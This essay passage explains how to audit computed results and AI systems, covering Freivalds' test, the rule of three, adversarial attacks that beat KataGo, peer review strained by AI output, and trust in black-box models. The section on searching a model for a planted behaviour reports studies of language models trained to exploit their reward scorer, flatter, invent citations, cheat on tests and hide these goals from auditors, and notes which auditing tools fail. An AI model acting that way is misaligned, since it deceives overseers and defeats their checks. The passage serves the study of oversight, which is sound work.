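The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0) would have missed the error because they ignore the second column of *C*, but (0, 1) would have caught it. For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible vectors catch a wrong product. This is because the vectors can be grouped into pairs that differ only in whether they include a given column with an error in it. Including that column changes the gap between the two answers by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both vectors in a pair. A wrong product therefore passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, and *k* tests with fresh random vectors with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 tests.

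For large matrices, testing a product takes much less work than computing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. One test takes about 3 million, so 20 tests take about 6 per cent as many.

The checker's own coin tosses determine the chance of missing an error, so the check works equally well whether the program that produced *C* was careful, careless or malicious, as long as the program couldn't predict the tosses. Proof assistants also check a result regardless of its source. But both kinds of check have a narrow scope. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, so an auditor could use Freivalds' test to confirm that a computer had done the network's arithmetic correctly. Even with correct arithmetic, the network could still diagnose cancer in a healthy patient.

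### What a run of clean tests proves

Nobody has a formula for checking a diagnosis, but a hospital can compare a sample of diagnoses with what doctors later find. Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of all cases. The chance that *n* independent cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, this chance is below 5 per cent, so an auditor who sees no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about

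3/*n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an auditor who runs *n* tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 failures if people use the system a million times. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million clean tests. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

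The rule assumes that the auditor notices every failure and draws the tests at random from the cases that arise in use. If Bun's 60,000 tests had been a random sample of what its users do, passing them all would have put the translation's failure rate below one in 20,000. But the rule did not apply, because programmers had chosen the tests.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

A random sample also becomes a poor guide when conditions change, and conditions change most when an opponent chooses them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to download. They trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

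The attacking program was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Searching more positions per move helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72 per cent of the games when it searched ten million positions per move.

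People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

Suppose that KataGo had won 3,000 games in a row against professionals. By the rule of three, it would lose fewer than one game in 1,000 to players like them. The calculation would be correct, but KataGo would still lose nearly every game to Pelrine, because none of those professionals had tried to trap a ring. A change in conditions can have the same effect without an opponent, for example when a hospital starts to treat younger patients.

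Once people know about a fault, they can try to remove it, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found this surprisingly hard. They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacking program. After some further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of its games.
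- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then beat the final version in 81 per cent of games.
- They built a Go program around a different kind of network, and it fell for rings as well.

The defences helped somewhat, since attackers found the nine-round version harder to beat when it had more time to compute. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and people can easily defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fault comes from training a program only against itself, because it then never plays an opponent that doesn't share its weaknesses.

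Neither team had to know what KataGo's network computes. They needed an unmistakable sign of failure, which a lost game provides, and a way to play many games with little effort. A search like this can find faults that random tests would almost always miss. But when a search finds nothing, the auditor can't calculate a limit like 3/*n*, because a more skilful search might have succeeded.

### Searching a model for a planted behaviour

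Auditors who have a copy of a network can also examine its activations and training data. Researchers test how well this works by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and not to admit that this was its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

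Three successes out of four are encouraging, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The teams also couldn't play again once they had learned the answer. Other researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test for such agents. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four copies of a language model to show each behaviour, making 56 models. Half learned from examples of the behaviour and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model, by one of two methods, not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses. The researchers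 counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper that got the model to continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
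| Records of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in the table work by putting the model in situations where its training not to confess has less effect, rather than by looking inside it. For example, a model that learned a behaviour from documents may write another such document when given plain text to continue. The first tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents. But on models that had learned from examples and had the stricter training against confessing, the tools' average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two points.

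Tools that examine activations helped on some of the easier models but had little effect or did harm on the harder ones. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model biased against AI regulation. With a helper and plain text, the agent found the same bias 15 times out of 16. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder picked out directions for the format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor who knew more about how programmers cheat might have followed up on that clue.

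A more capable auditor might do better than these results suggest, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Real faults may be harder to find, because behaviours that researchers plant by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than those that develop during ordinary training. All 56 models had a fault to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

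The success rates help show how much a clean report lowers the chance that a model is faulty. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden behaviour and that the auditor never flags a sound model as faulty. An auditor who finds 58 per cent of the faulty models passes about 88 models, of which about 8 are faulty, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20 to about 10 per cent. If the auditor finds only 22 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 16 per cent.

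### Experts who have answered the same question

Much work has no planted fault to find and no single right answer, so the auditor has to know the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for its experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then graded the results from 1 to 6 as if reviewing for a leading conference.

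They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. An auditor who only checked that the code ran and the numbers matched would have passed both papers.

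The reviewers objected to the reasoning. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a network, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. David Africa, who reviewed the first, thought the methods were bizarre and the results seemed to have been chosen after the fact. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell which experiments were missing without needing to know how Claude works.

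But they knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two papers are also a very small sample, though a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues have released most of the material so other experts can judge it, and they plan to test newer models.

Ordinary reviewers seldom know the question so well. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on about half of those, they disagree on about 25.

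Reviewers with little time have often treated good writing as a sign of careful work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that AI has destroyed this connection by making competent prose easy to produce, and proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing. The two papers by agents don't fit his argument well, because their bad writing was still a fair warning. Both reviewers complained that the prose was almost impenetrable, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a clearer version. But reviewers can't rely on that warning, since a later model could write clearly and reason just as badly.

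### When reviewers cannot keep up

Even good reviewers can only audit what they have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The data cover 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

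When the company reached its target after ten months, it was making 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 changes the company had made before, 11 of them without human review, it now made 310, about 99 of them without human review.

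People also commented less often on the changes they did review. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half were approved without comment throughout. The record of such an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or glanced at it and clicked.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more repairs in the following two weeks. The AI reviewers may have caught what people had stopped catching, or human review may never have caught much. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that nobody can maintain, may also take longer to appear, and these measures would miss them. The study covers one company with many new projects and no limit on its spending on AI tools, so other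 companies may see different results.

The company could train more reviewers, but they would need to find faults in code they had not written, and programmers who learn with an AI assistant seem to get less practice at that.

### Machines that check machines

If people can't read everything, other machines can do some of the checking. Two checkers are better than one only if they miss different things. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of the faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they always miss the same faults, they both miss 20 per cent, and the second checker has added nothing. In between, the share is

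0.04 + 0.16*c*,

where *c* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 12 per cent.

AI reviewers seem to make similar criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a human would, although part of the overlap could be a good sign, because two thorough reviewers who find most of the faults will often find the same ones.

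AI reviewers can still add a great deal to a human panel. The scientists judged that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by an AI were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only about 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who took part in a trial at AAAI, another large AI conference. Of those who answered, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4 per cent thought the AI had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, so it doesn't show how many faults the AI found.

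In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do judges between them without having to trust either. Suppose one model claims that a long contract lets the customer cancel within 30 days, and the other replies that clause 14 forbids it. The judge then only has to read clause 14, not the whole contract. This works if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for weak points.

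In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote passages, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent without help. These questions suit debate because a single quotation can often settle them. But a long chain of reasoning may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate, and two copies of one model may share a false belief that neither will challenge. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate for long arguments, but they supported it with a mathematical proof that has its own assumptions, not a trial with real models.

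### Who checks the checker

An auditor who uses an AI reviewer has to know how reliable it is. A second reviewer could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second. The layman Hardwig describes faces the same regress when he asks one expert about another.

The chain of checks can stop at something simple enough for a person to check. In Freivalds' test this is a little arithmetic, in a formal proof it is the proof checker's kernel and the statement being proved, and in a debate about a contract it is one clause. Each is much smaller than the work it helps to check. Nobody has found a small enough final step for questions such as whether a research project was worth doing.

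Auditors can also measure a checker by giving it cases with known answers, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. The cases must include both sound and faulty work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents repeatedly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer was right both times, but a program that rejects everything would also have been right. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the reviewer apart from such a program without some good papers. The known cases may also contain errors, as did the benchmarks whose tests rejected correct programs.

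Comparing the faults two checkers find gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose a program has 50 faults, each checker finds 40 and they have 32 in common. The auditor doesn't know the total but can see that the second checker found 32 of the first one's 40, or 80 per cent. If the 40 faults the second checker found are also 80 per cent of the total, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. Together the checkers found 48, so two remain.

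This calculation fails when the checkers share a blind spot. Suppose both find the same 40 faults and miss the same ten. Because the second checker found everything the first did, the auditor wrongly concludes that no faults remain. The more the checkers' blind spots overlap, the more the auditor underestimates the number of remaining faults. An auditor can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of checker, such as a person, a set of tests and a model from another company, but can't easily measure how different their blind spots are.

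### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think a good record justifies trust in a system that nobody can explain. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people are justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if the process that produces them is usually right. Evidence that it is can include tests of the program, agreement with other models and with measurements, past successes, and the skill of the people who built it. None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation step by step, so even a process that is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense could deserve trust.

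London (2019) makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors have prescribed lithium, like metformin, for decades without knowing for certain why it works. London thinks medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete to be a safe guide, so a hospital should ask whether careful tests have shown that a system is accurate for a particular task.

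The history of heart drugs strongly supports this argument. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The reasoning was simple and convincing, but when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. Doctors needed the trial results to learn that the reasoning was wrong.

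In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the other side, arguing that people should use models simple enough to understand when decisions are important. Her best example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these entries, 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that three short rules about a person's age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. A defendant could check their result by hand, and a judge could see that they leave out the seriousness of the present crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

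London's argument doesn't help to defend COMPAS, because COMPAS has no better record than the three rules. Rudin thinks simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data come as a table of meaningful quantities. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, methods varied in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Using models that people could read, her team found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method would have. She accepts that neural networks do far better than older methods on images, though she thinks engineers can make those networks partly understandable too. Her advice to use readable models is much harder to follow for tasks such as summarising a contract or writing a program, which nobody has reduced to a few simple rules.

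Rudin also rejects the popular compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first 90 per cent of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, they may use different information. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that reproduced COMPAS scores partly from a person's race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could produce the same scores. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even approximate explanations can help doctors use a system and make the two more accurate together. Trials could test that claim for any particular system.

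Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest questioning the system instead. People can't inspect one another's brains, and often give false reasons for their own actions without knowing it, yet they learn whom to trust by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions and looking for contradictions. Chater and Myers suggest doing the same with AI for as long as it is in use. They admit that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable. Claude's wrong account of how it adds would be hard to expose this way, because the method it described is consistent.

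London and Rudin agree that a plausible explanation is not enough reason to trust a system. The heart drugs show that an explanation can't replace a track record, so Rudin's simple models need testing too. But a record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and KataGo's excellent record did not reveal its weakness with rings. People who understand what a model depends on may be able to predict when its record will no longer apply. If three of the 400 blood measurements predict as well as all of them, a hospital should use the three, because its doctors can then ask whether a new machine or a younger patient would change those measurements. If the simple version is clearly worse, patients are better off with the opaque one, and the hospital has to keep comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes. That comparison will reveal a change in conditions only after the system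 has begun to make mistakes.
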